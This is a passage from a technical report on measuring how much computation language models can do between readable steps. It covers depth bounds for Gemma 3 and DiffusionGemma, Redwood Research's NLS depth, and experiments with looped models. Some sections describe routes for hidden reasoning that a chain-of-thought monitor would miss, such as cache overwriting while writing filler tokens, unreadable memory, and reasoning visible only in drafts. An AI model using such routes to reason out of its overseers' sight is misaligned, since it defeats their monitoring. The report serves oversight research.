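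Loops also have limits. Merrill and Sabharwal's work on padding shows that a model with enough blank tokens can solve the problems in NC, the class that parallel computers can solve very fast, if the number of loops grows like a power of log n, where n is the input length. Most theorists believe that some problems in P lie outside NC, and for those the number of loops would have to grow faster than any power of log n.

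The same reasoning applies to models that feed back vectors instead of words. He and colleagues show that a model with a fixed number of latent steps has the same upper limit on what it can compute as a single pass. If the number of latent steps grows with the problem, the vectors can replace the written chain. In the permutation problem, for example, a vector can hold the current arrangement at least as well as a token can. The theorems prove that long serial work has to happen somewhere between question and answer, but they don't prove that it has to happen in text.

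### From growing inputs to real models

All of these classes describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal warned in 2022 that their limits apply to inputs that are "large enough", and that a transformer might easily solve the same problems on small inputs. Logarithms also grow very slowly. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, and large models have more layers than that.

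In the permutation problem, the 2025 construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n permutations if each layer has its own weights, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists, each up to 1,024 long, of the 60 even permutations. They recorded the longest list on which a model of each depth was at least 95% accurate. The best models showed a clear trend, needing about 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8 layers.

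| Permutations | Rounds of pairing | Layers in the proof | Layer applications in the looped proof | Layers by the trend in trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 29 | 57 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 45 | 89 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 85 | 169 | 80 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are extrapolations, since 24 layers correspond to only about 310 permutations. If they are right, a model with 32 layers could work through all 1,000 permutations in one pass, without writing anything. This is compatible with the theorem that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve the problem in general, which implies only that a 32-layer model must fail at some list length.

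The proofs also don't give the smallest number of layers that is enough. The models in He et al. tracked about 8 permutations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The construction in the proof would use 33 layers for 110 permutations. To promise that a model cannot do a task in one pass, a developer needs to know the minimum number of layers the task requires, and the theorems don't give that number for realistic input lengths.

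In another respect, the theorems make models look stronger than they are. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to solve connectivity for 128 points, but their construction also needs one blank token for every triple of points, or about 2.1 million blanks. By the same formula, 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion points, but the model would need about 10²⁸ blanks.

Training may also fail to find a solution that the architecture allows. He and colleagues tried a related problem that TC⁰ circuits can solve at every length, but without written steps their models got only a quarter of the answers right on long lists. They also gave Qwen3 models, which have dozens of layers, the problem of 60 even permutations, described in words as a series of rotations of an object. Without written reasoning, none scored above 0.03, even with only four rotations. Unfamiliarity with the task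 probably explains more of this failure than depth does. The models did equally badly on a version in which the order of the rotations doesn't matter and a shallow circuit is enough. Even with its full written reasoning, the largest model was right only 62% of the time on four rotations and 29% on eight.

The unproved separations are a smaller worry. If TC⁰ equalled NC¹, shallow circuits could solve the permutation problem at every length, but they might be enormous, and training would still have to find them. A more practical limitation is that many of the classic results only rule out models that solve every case, not models that solve most cases. He et al. therefore define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy any shallow circuit can reach. For the even permutations, that ceiling is no better than guessing once the lists are long enough. When the circuits can use majority gates,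 this result depends on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, because proving it without that assumption would settle whether they do. The ceiling is unknown for most tasks that people care about.

### Where a depth limit should bind

The team method works for permutations because two permutations combine into one that is no more complicated than either. Some problems seem to have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to planning in Markov decision processes, where someone chooses an action at each stage and what happens next depends partly on chance. An example is running a warehouse for 1,000 days with uncertain demand. The standard method starts on the last day, works out the best order and the resulting value for every possible stock level, and uses those values to plan the day before. Each day's plan depends on the values for the day after, so the method takes 1,000 rounds.

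Merging two days into one doesn't work well here, because the combined rule has to cover every first order together with every way of responding to the demand that follows. With ten possible orders and ten possible levels of demand, there are already 10¹¹ combinations, and the number grows extremely fast with each further merge. If demand were certain, the days would merge easily, because the best route from Monday's stock to Wednesday's would be the best combination of a Monday-to-Tuesday route and a Tuesday-to-Wednesday route. The doubling method for graphs would then find the best overall route in about ten rounds.

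Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning under uncertainty is as hard to parallelise as any problem in P. So if P is larger than NC, no method can solve it in a number of rounds that grows like any power of log n. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) lists other problems that may be hard to parallelise, including cellular automata (grids of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours) and the simulation of physical systems.

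A depth limit affects the two types of problem very differently. On permutations, trained models needed 4.8 extra layers each time the list doubled, so cutting a model from 44 layers to 22 would shorten the longest list it can handle in one pass by a factor of about 24. On a task whose stages don't merge and each take a fixed number of layers, the same cut would only halve the number of stages the model can complete. Looping through the same layers a second time greatly extends what a model can do silently on tasks whose stages merge, but at best doubles it on the others.

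In absolute terms, however, models run out of depth first on tasks that don't merge. If each stage of a plan takes four layers, a 44-layer model can look 11 stages ahead without writing anything down, and a 22-layer model only five. Neither could work through a plan with 1,000 uncertain stages unless it found a good approximation. The hardness proofs concern exact solutions to the most difficult cases, but people usually set subgoals, ignore unlikely outcomes and accept a plan that is good enough.

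## Measuring how much a model can compute between readable steps

Complexity theory describes what happens as inputs grow, so it does not measure the depth of a particular model. Layers can be counted, but "layer" has no fixed meaning. An attention layer performs more operations in sequence than a simple linear layer, and it is unclear whether the small normalisation operations that rescale vectors between the larger parts should count as layers. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed counting elementary operations instead. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can carry out without producing anything readable.

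### From a network to a circuit

The calculation treats a neural network as a circuit whose wires carry ordinary numbers instead of single bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number.

A gate has at most two inputs, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Neural networks consist mostly of such sums, so these rounds make up much of their depth.

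Different circuits can compute the same function, and some are deeper than they need to be. The definition therefore uses the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

Here f is the function the network computes. The maximum is the length of the longest path through one circuit, and the minimum is the smallest such length across circuits. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the number of network parameters. Otherwise, a huge table listing the right answer for every possible input would count as a circuit, and a very deep network could look shallow.

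This gives the depth of a whole computation, including any readable steps. To find the opaque part, an analyst joins all the forward passes behind a response into one circuit, with a copy of the network for each token, and marks the nodes that a person can read. In a standard language model, these are the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. Each marked node u is a function fᵘ of the marked nodes that feed into it, and the opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(fᵘ) over all marked nodes. For a standard language model, this is the depth of a single forward pass, however many tokens the model writes.

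### A network of depth nine

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own code already describes one. The algorithm of Brown-Cohen and colleagues works backwards from each readable node until it reaches the next readable nodes. At each operation, it adds the operation's own depth to the largest depth among the operations that supply its inputs. It then keeps the largest total found from any readable node.

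Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. The hidden neurons then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron has a single input, so it needs one multiplication and one ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each neuron has four inputs. The four multiplications happen at the same time (1), adding the products takes two rounds (2), and ReLU comes last (1), for a depth of 4.
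- The output needs one round of multiplications and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 47 operations, but no chain is longer than nine. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, it would perform about two million operations, but the depth would rise only to 25. The measure depends little on how much a network does in parallel, as its designers intended.

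### The Gemma 3 models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with published weights. T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | Bound at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
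| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each adds 169 operations to the longest chain. The other four layers attend to the whole text and add 181 each at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Looking up the input token and producing the output add another 48, so the total is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

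The 27B model has roughly 27 times as many parameters as the 1B model but only 2.6 times the depth, because most of the extra parameters make it wider. Text length hardly affects depth, since doubling the text adds only eight operations to the 1B model's longest chain.

A hand calculation can take several hours, so the team also wrote a program that derives a bound from a model's code in seconds. For Gemma 3, the program's bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses shortcuts. For example, when a network adds a constant to a long sum, the program may count an extra round, even though the constant could have been included in the sum from the start.

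### How depth grows in five designs

The same method shows how depth grows as a model gets larger or works for longer. In the formulas below, L is the number of layers, D is the number of entries in each vector, T is the number of tokens, and T_cot is the number of latent reasoning steps. O(...) means that depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, up to a constant factor. The last column gives the expression's value for 48 layers, vectors of 4,096 entries, 131,072 tokens and 1,000 latent steps. These values leave out the constant factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

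| Design | Opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | O(L (log T + log D)) | 1,392 |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) | About 1.6 million |
| Continuous latent chain of thought | O(L × T_cot (log T + log D)) | About 1.4 million |
| Persistent unreadable memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D | None |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | Depth of one round of revision | 1,392, if each round is one transformer pass |

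In a standard transformer, each layer sums over the entries of a vector, which takes log D sequential steps, and attention also sums over the tokens of the text, which takes log T. The layers run one after another, so the formula multiplies these step counts by L.

A recurrent network carries a running state from each token to the next, instead of looking back at all earlier tokens through attention. An unreadable chain can still only move up through the layers or across to later tokens. It takes at most L steps up and T steps across, so the formula has L + T, not L × T. But because T is no longer inside a logarithm, doubling the length of a long text nearly doubles the depth.

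Each step in a continuous latent chain of thought, as in Coconut, adds the depth of a full forward pass. If a model with persistent memory stores vectors that nobody can read, retrieves them in a later conversation, processes them and stores the result, the chain can continue for as long as people use the system.

A text diffusion model drafts a whole stretch of text and then revises it over many rounds. If people can read every draft, and the model passes nothing else between rounds, only the computation within one round counts as opaque. But DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, also passes a vector for each token position to the next round. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the model's depth both with and without counting these vectors as readable. The bound is 23,571 if they are readable and 608,016 if they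 are not, assuming the maximum of 48 rounds. These are 1.1 and 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the corresponding standard model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the larger figure would typically be about a third as high.

To find out which figure is closer to the truth, they removed most of the information from the vectors. Each vector is a blend of token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. When they kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3%, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of the kept tokens matched or resembled the final text at the same position or nearby, so the vectors seem to carry mostly guesses about the wording.

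They also found reasoning that the final text leaves out. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, while writing "Gold" for any 3 in the units place. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". This was visible only in the drafts. Engels and colleagues warn that different training, such as much more reinforcement learning, might make such vectors far harder to read.

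### Redwood Research's version

For DiffusionGemma, the result changes by a factor of 26 depending on what counts as readable. In September 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a fixed rule for deciding this. It calls its version of the measure NLS depth, short for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth.

The rule depends mainly on how a model was built and trained. A node counts as a text node if it meets three conditions. First, pretraining must have taught the model to produce material people can understand at that node, including code and images as well as prose. Second, the node may output only tokens that acquired their meaning in pretraining, apart from a few markers with a known function. Third, the developer must not have changed the model to process those tokens as another kind of data.

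The third condition rules out systems that appear to communicate in words but actually pass vectors. For example, a developer could train one network to turn a model's internal vector into a long block of text, and another to reconstruct the vector from that text. Redwood Research also disqualifies a node if training sends error signals back through it to adjust earlier computations. Such signals would shape the node's content to suit the next part of the network, whether or not people could still understand it.

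Coconut's vectors and invented tokens with no connection to human language fail the test, but the tokens of an ordinary chain of thought pass it, even after heavy reinforcement learning. If several agents exchange only such ordinary text, the whole system is as deep as its deepest single forward pass.

The circuits also differ slightly from those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer this gives approximately

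NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ again means rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A detailed count by Redwood Research gives 1,954.

No open-source model that reasons in a written chain of thought has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so doubling the depth takes 16 times as many active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, this trend implies depth will double every three to four years.

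Architectural changes can increase depth much faster. A latent reasoner the size of Gemma 3 1B would pass a depth of 17,000 on its ninth latent step. Running all of a model's layers twice immediately adds as much depth as the ordinary trend adds in three or four years.

DeltaNets replace some of a transformer's attention with a running state that the model updates at every token. Their depth grows only like a power of log T, rather than in proportion to the length of the text as in the recurrent network above. This is because two successive updates combine into one, much as two permutations do, so a circuit can combine them in pairs. The definition uses the shallowest circuit even if the real system works through the tokens one at a time, so Redwood Research classes DeltaNets as a moderate increase. Kimi-K3, an open model of this kind, is deeper per layer than ordinary transformers. Redwood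 considers this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

In test-time training, a model adjusts its own weights while it works on a response. The new weights can carry unreadable information from the end of one pass to the beginning of later ones, so each adjustment extends the longest opaque chain, which can become very long. Redwood Research acknowledges that counting the adjustments this way is debatable, because in the simplest form the model only trains itself to predict the text in front of it and may never learn to use the weights as a hidden notepad. Redwood is more worried about systems in which earlier training has optimised the adjustments to help with later answers. Training between conversations doesn't count, because it isn't part of how the system reasons about a problem.

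### How much a depth figure tells us

A depth figure means little without its counting rules. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counts five operations per layer, which would give Gemma 3 1B, with its 26 layers, a depth of 130. Redwood Research puts the model's depth at 1,954, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it at 4,490. Redwood's bound is lower than Brown-Cohen and colleagues' mainly because its gates can do several small operations at once and its circuit does most of the normalisation in parallel with other work. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculation, normalisation accounts for 82 of the 169 operations in a typical layer.

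The two hand calculations differ by a factor of 2.3, which is more than the effect of running every layer twice, so a reader comparing figures across them could easily infer a change of architecture where there was none. For example, the bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 is above the upper limit of 17,000 found for open models, but it comes from the automatic program, which uses the older rules and also counts a sorting operation that mixture-of-experts models like this one perform only for efficiency. Redwood Research suggests that companies with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a known model's depth, applying the same rules and the same effort to both.

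All these figures are upper bounds, which are more useful for safety than lower bounds because a bound of 4,490 operations rules out any longer opaque chain. The bound doesn't show that the model uses close to that many operations for reasoning. Comparing two bounds is less reliable, since one circuit may be better optimised than the other.

Depth also doesn't measure how well a model uses the operations it has. Developers can train a model to do several steps of its written reasoning inside one forward pass. Redwood Research counts no increase in depth for this, which is correct by the definition because the layers are the same, but the model now does more reasoning without writing it down. Developers still have to test a model to find out what it can plan this way.

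Deciding which nodes count as readable is partly a matter of judgement. Some systems feed a model a weighted blend of several token embeddings instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these blends readable, because they consist of familiar tokens and the training is unchanged. Redwood Research doesn't, because the blends never appeared in pretraining and have no clear counterpart in language. For a response with 1,000 blended tokens, the depths calculated under these two views differ by a factor of about 1,000.

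Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose settling such cases either by checking whether someone who sees only the node can answer questions about the model's reasoning, or by examining what training optimised the node to do. Redwood's rule uses the second approach because it gives an answer before anyone has spent money on training, but the rule ignores how the text turns out. If reinforcement learning reduces a chain of thought to gibberish, every token still counts as readable and NLS depth stays the same.

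Redwood Research decided against requiring that the text stay legible, partly because companies could then lower their reported depth by training the reasoning to look like clean English, which might make it less honest. The paraphrase test described earlier would be a better check on meaning, but nobody can run it before the model exists. NLS depth can therefore support the claim that long computation has to pass through tokens, but not the claim that people can understand those tokens.

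DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows another weakness of the depth measure. Each of its 61 layers performs two long normalisation procedures, which each add 100 to the depth, for a total of 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200. Each procedure takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't contain any planning. Redwood Research calls the result a flaw in its definition of depth. Removing the procedures shortens the longest path by only 25%, because other long chains run in parallel with them.

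This model is easy to treat as an exception, but the same problem could be harder to resolve where a long chain does a little real work. Redwood Research suggests that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of arithmetic along it. A thousand agents exchanging unreadable vectors can do far more hidden work than one agent reasoning in vectors for the same time, even if the longest chain is about the same. For such groups, Redwood proposes also tracking the total arithmetic done without readable text in between.

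These errors are small compared with the differences the measure was designed to detect. In the cases above, counting rules and unusual components change the result by at most a factor of two or three, while switching to long latent reasoning changes it by a factor of hundreds or thousands. NLS depth is therefore useful for checking whether a design has removed the readable bottleneck, but too imprecise to rank two ordinary transformers whose depths differ by 30%.

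### When a cap on loops does not cap depth

Running a fixed number of loops per token can keep a looped transformer's depth limited, depending on what the model stores in its cache. Normally each loop has its own cache entries. On the third loop, for example, attention reads what earlier tokens stored on their third loops, so the cache carries no information from a late loop back to an early one.

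Storing separate entries for every loop takes a lot of memory, so a 2025 design for looped models lets later loops overwrite the entries of earlier ones. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has room for only five sets of entries. The sixth loop then overwrites what the first loop stored. When the model processes the next token, its first loop reads the previous token's sixth-loop result. The model can develop that result over the following loops and store it in the same place, where the first loop of the token after that can read it.

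Each token can thus add about five loops to an unreadable chain. After 1,000 tokens the chain can be about 5,000 loops long, even though no token received more than ten loops. The model still writes tokens, but the words could be filler while the reasoning continues in the cache. The September version of NLS depth did not mention this route, but Redwood Research notes in its November revision that depth in this design grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

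The circuit only shows that such a chain is possible, and a model would still have to learn to use it. But anyone verifying a limit on depth needs to know the number of loops, which stored results each loop can read, and whether a reported depth covers a single token or the whole response. In this design, the depth per token could stay fixed while the depth of the whole response grew with every token the model wrote.

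## Experiments with looped and latent-reasoning models

A bound on depth limits how long a hidden computation can be. To measure how much a model gains from such computation, researchers have trained looped models and compared them with ordinary ones. A developer who rules out looping gives up that gain, so these experiments are the best available guide to how much capability is lost by limiting depth. Their results differ widely, mainly because they hold different factors equal when comparing models.

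### More loops with the same weights

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the research model described earlier, which loops the middle four of its eight blocks. It has 3.5 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 800 billion tokens. They varied the number of loops at random during training, averaging about 32, so that the model would work at many depths. With 32 loops, it does about as much arithmetic per token as a standard model with 50 billion parameters.

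These are the model's scores, in percent, as the number of loops rises:

| Test | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 23.0 | 32.5 | 34.4 | 38.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 36.1 | 45.1 | 48.7 | 65.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 23.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 |

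Recall of simple facts levels off early, while harder questions keep benefiting. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the model solved none with one loop and between 35% and 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the scoring treated the format of the answer. More material in the prompt also made more loops useful. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, but only after about 32 when it contained 25 to 50. (The team also describes HellaSwag as close to its peak after eight loops, which is hard to reconcile with the scores above.)

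After 180 billion training tokens, the looped network solved 9.0% of the GSM8K problems, and the same network trained with a single pass through its middle blocks solved 1.8%. But the looped network did roughly ten times as much arithmetic per token, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from depth and how much from extra computation.

Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, was trained on far more data, 7.7 trillion tokens. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The researchers started with eight loops but cut the number to four after training became unstable. The smaller model scored 82% on a set of 500 competition maths problems, compared with 60% for Qwen3 4B, an ordinary model with almost three times as many parameters. On MMLU, which depends more on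 knowledge, it scored 67% and Qwen3 4B scored 73%.

The smaller Ouro reasoning model scored higher when it ran more loops. On OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level science and maths problems, it scored 2% with one loop, 60% with two, 71% with three and 72% with four. Qwen3 1.7B, an ordinary model of similar size, scored 56%. The 2% doesn't measure the ability of a shallow model, because the Ouro network had learned to rely on its later loops. To measure how much a depth limit reduces performance, researchers have to train a model for the limited depth, not just stop a deeper one early.

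Performance dropped when models ran more loops than they were trained with. The larger Ouro model's score on OlympiadBench fell from 76% with four loops to 39% with eight. An operator therefore can't always make a looped model stronger by raising the loop count, and the count used in training acts as a soft cap. This is a weak safeguard, though, since Geiping and colleagues' model was trained with varying loop counts and still worked well with 64.

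### Looping helps with reasoning, not stored knowledge

*The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to solve synthetic word problems that each take 15 arithmetic operations. A model with four layers and 50 million parameters solved 46.3% of them. Reusing the four layers to reach a depth of 12 raised accuracy to 62.05%. An ordinary model with 12 separate layers and 150 million parameters reached practically the same accuracy, 61.15%. At equal depth and with about equal arithmetic, the extra weights did not improve accuracy.

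To measure knowledge, they had models with 5 million and 20 million parameters memorise a sequence of 640,000 random numbers. A random sequence has no pattern, so a model can only predict it by storing it. Larger models stored more, but going through the layers two or three times made almost no difference. Zhu, Wang and colleagues found the same with invented biographies, using models of 1 to 40 million parameters. The models stored about two bits per parameter, whether or not they looped through their layers four times.

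Both results come from tiny models and artificial data, but the pattern also appears in the larger models. Geiping and colleagues gave their looped model science questions with and without a relevant fact in the prompt. The fact raised its score from 38% to 49%, while the score of OLMo 2, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 46% to 53%. The gap between them shrank from 8 points to 4, which suggests that the looped model mostly lacked facts.

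This helps developers who want weak steps, because they can limit a model's depth and still give it as much knowledge as before by adding parameters. The limit mainly restricts how far the model can combine what it knows before it writes something, and the model can often do that combining in writing instead.

Looping can also help without adding depth. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without any written working. On expressions with up to 24 operations, a model with 12 separate layers got 35% right, while a model with three layers looped four times, which has the same depth and uses the same amount of computation, got 92%. They suggest that a model with shared weights has to learn a repeated procedure only once, while an ordinary model has to learn it again in different layers. If this holds for larger models, a developer working under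 a depth limit could still get some of the benefit of looping by reusing a few layers instead of stacking many different ones.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, varied the depth more systematically, running a four-layer block between one and 12 times. Accuracy followed the formula

accuracy = α log D + β,

where D is the number of layer applications and α and β are constants for each group of tasks. Each doubling of depth therefore adds the same number of percentage points. On simple reasoning tasks, depth from looping raised accuracy 1.19 times as fast as depth from new layers. The formula also implies that a limit that halves depth costs a fixed number of points, with no sudden collapse, at least over the range of 4 to 48 layers that they tested.

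### Comparisons at equal cost

A fair estimate of how much looping hurts performance has to count the extra arithmetic that looped models do. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, gave all their models the same training compute. To test plain looping, they replaced most of the separate layers of a standard 315-million-parameter model with shared ones, which reduced the number of parameters but kept the total depth the same. Validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, rose from 2.782 to 2.808 when each shared layer ran twice, and to 2.878 when each ran four times.

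Their own design did better by letting some tokens stop early. A small network called a router uses each token's vector to determine whether it goes through the shared layers again. With at most two runs, loss fell to 2.751, because the compute saved on easy tokens left enough to train on 27 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. When both models were trained on 20 billion tokens, the routed one needed 25% less compute and was still slightly better. In tests with up to three runs, the routed model did worse than the standard model at 135 million parameters, but matched or often beat it from 360 million to 1.7 billion.

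This experiment supports lower average depth, since many tokens evidently don't need every layer. It doesn't test a cap on depth, because the hardest tokens still go through the full depth, and those tokens matter most for hidden reasoning.

At equal compute, an ordinary looped model that runs some layers twice must be narrower or have fewer separate layers than a model without loops, so it can store less. According to a scaling law that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss in *SMELT*, running a block r times is equivalent to having only about r^0.46 separate blocks. Two runs count as 1.4 blocks and four as 1.9, so the looped model performs worse than one without loops at the same compute. The cause might be looping itself or just having fewer parameters.

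The SMELT experiments resolve this by matching models on three measures at once: arithmetic per token, total parameters, and attention cache size. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which the number of parameters can grow without more arithmetic per token. One ordinary model has 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 entries and 192 experts per layer. Its looped counterpart runs the middle six layers twice, making 18 layer applications. To offset the arithmetic of the extra six, the team narrowed the vectors to 1,056 entries. This made each expert smaller, so they raised the number of experts to 288 per layer to restore the parameter total. They also changed the attention heads to keep the cache about the same size. The looped model ended up with 0.4% more parameters and about 3% more arithmetic per token.

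They repeated the comparison at four sizes, with up to 54 billion parameters in total and about 1.6 billion active, and at four levels of sparsity, which is roughly the share of a model's parameters that stay idle for each token. The looped model had the lower loss at every size and sparsity level. To turn this into a compute saving, they fitted a curve to each design. With the best division of compute between model size and training data, the lowest loss a design can reach with training compute C is

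L(C) = E + k · C^(−γ),

where E is the loss that no amount of compute removes and k depends on the sparsity. The exponent γ was 0.237 for ordinary models and 0.250 for looped ones, so the looped models improved slightly faster as compute grew. The saving is the fraction of compute that the looped design avoids in reaching the same loss. The table gives the estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets, and measures compute in arithmetic operations.

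| Training compute | 85% sparse | 95% sparse | 97% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 10.0% (1 to 22) | 7.8% (3 to 15) | 6.8% (4 to 14) |
| 10²¹ | 18.0% (8 to 28) | 15.8% (10 to 25) | 14.7% (8 to 25) |
| 10²² (extrapolated) | 23.5% (8 to 42) | 20.9% (0 to 48) | 19.6% (0 to 51) |

The headline result of 6.8% to 18% covers the first two rows. It is a range of estimates under different conditions, not a margin of error, and the bottom row suggests that the saving may keep growing. The results don't support extrapolating much further, though. By a rough calculation, even the small Ouro model took more than 100 times as much training compute as the largest run in the SMELT study.

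Newer work points the same way but measures different things. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (October 2026) reports that looping reduced both the data and the total training compute that one-billion-parameter models needed to reach a given loss. Looping increased the compute per token, but the models needed so much less text that the total fell. This result is for the over-trained regime, where developers train a small model on far more text than would make the best use of training compute, usually because small models take less compute to run. *Truncate or Not?* (October 2026) uses 592 training runs with up to 16 loops to study a training method that sends the error signal back through only some of the loops. This saves compute but also reduces the benefit of looping.

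### Why the press figure is so much larger

*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) cites unnamed studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less compute. The experiments above support savings of about that size in parameters, but not in compute.

| Models compared | Looped model's saving | What stays the same or gets worse |
|---|---|---|
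| Ouro 1.4B and Qwen3 4B, with similar scores on many tests | 65% of parameters | About 40% more arithmetic per token |
| Four layers looped to a depth of 12, and 12 separate layers | 67% of parameters | Same depth, similar arithmetic |
| Mixture-of-Recursions and a standard model, same training data | 47% of parameters, 25% of training compute | Same maximum depth |
| SMELT and an ordinary mixture of experts, same loss | 6.8% to 18% of training compute | Similar parameters, arithmetic per token and cache |

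The press figure may therefore be a parameter saving that someone described as a compute saving. According to *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), looping improves a model of fixed size by using more compute, while sparsity improves a model of fixed compute by adding parameters.

Comparisons between models from different developers can also show large reductions in training compute. Qwen3 4B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Ouro, so Ouro probably used less than half as much training compute in total, despite its loops. But the two models learned from different data, and Ouro's last stage of pretraining included many questions with worked answers, which could explain some of its lead in maths. The SMELT comparison avoids this problem because both designs were trained on the same tokens in the same order.

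### What a depth limit would cost

Without SMELT's extra depth, a developer needs between 7% and 22% more training compute to reach the same loss. These figures follow from SMELT's savings of 6.8% and 18%, since 1 / (1 − 0.068) = 1.07 and 1 / (1 − 0.18) = 1.22. They apply to a limit that allows the depth ordinary models already have but rules out running half the layers twice.

A tighter limit would cost more. While choosing their design, the SMELT team trained models of different depths with about the same compute, parameters and cache, all at the second-smallest size:

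| Design | Layer applications per token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 9 layers | 9 | 1.9638 |
| Ordinary, 12 layers | 12 | 1.9445 |
| Ordinary, 15 layers | 15 | 1.9457 |
| Ordinary, 18 layers | 18 | 1.9542 |
| Looped, 8 layers | 12 | 1.9591 |
| Looped, 10 layers | 15 | 1.9389 |
| Looped, 12 layers | 18 | 1.9257 |
| Looped, 14 layers | 21 | 1.9433 |

An ordinary model of this size doesn't improve with more than 12 layers, because extra layers make it too narrow. Cutting it from 12 layers to nine raises the loss by 0.019, about as much as giving up the best looped design. A limit at nine would therefore raise the loss roughly twice as much as a limit at 12. With a limit of 12 layer applications, the ordinary model beats the looped one, so the advantage of shared weights in the arithmetic experiment doesn't extend to general text here. The team trained each configuration only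 once, so small differences in the table may be chance.

Running the middle layers three or four times gave losses of 1.9385 and 1.9360, better than no looping but worse than running them twice. At this size, then, the commercial incentive is mostly to increase depth by about half, not tenfold. GLM-5.4's loop is similarly modest, making the model a little over a third deeper. Larger models might benefit from more loops, but the team didn't test this.

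The gains also differed between kinds of work. At 10²¹ operations and 95% sparsity, the estimated saving was 20.4% on code but 14.8% on web text. The looped models gained more on long documents, and their advantage on tests grew from 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points when the prompt included an example. They also did better on most tests than their lower loss would predict. A depth limit would probably be a greater disadvantage for a coding assistant than the average gain suggests.

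However, the SMELT study compares models using equal arithmetic, not equal time. A processor has to run layers in order, so 18 layer applications usually take longer than 12, even if the total arithmetic is the same. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra loop in a looped model adds delay and, in standard implementations, cache memory. If time per token were proportional to the number of layer applications, a 12-layer model could write 150 tokens while the looped one wrote 100. None of these studies let the shallower model use the spare time to write more, so its true disadvantage could be smaller than 7% to 22%. It could also be larger if later training on hard problems makes depth more valuable.

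### Passing vectors from token to token

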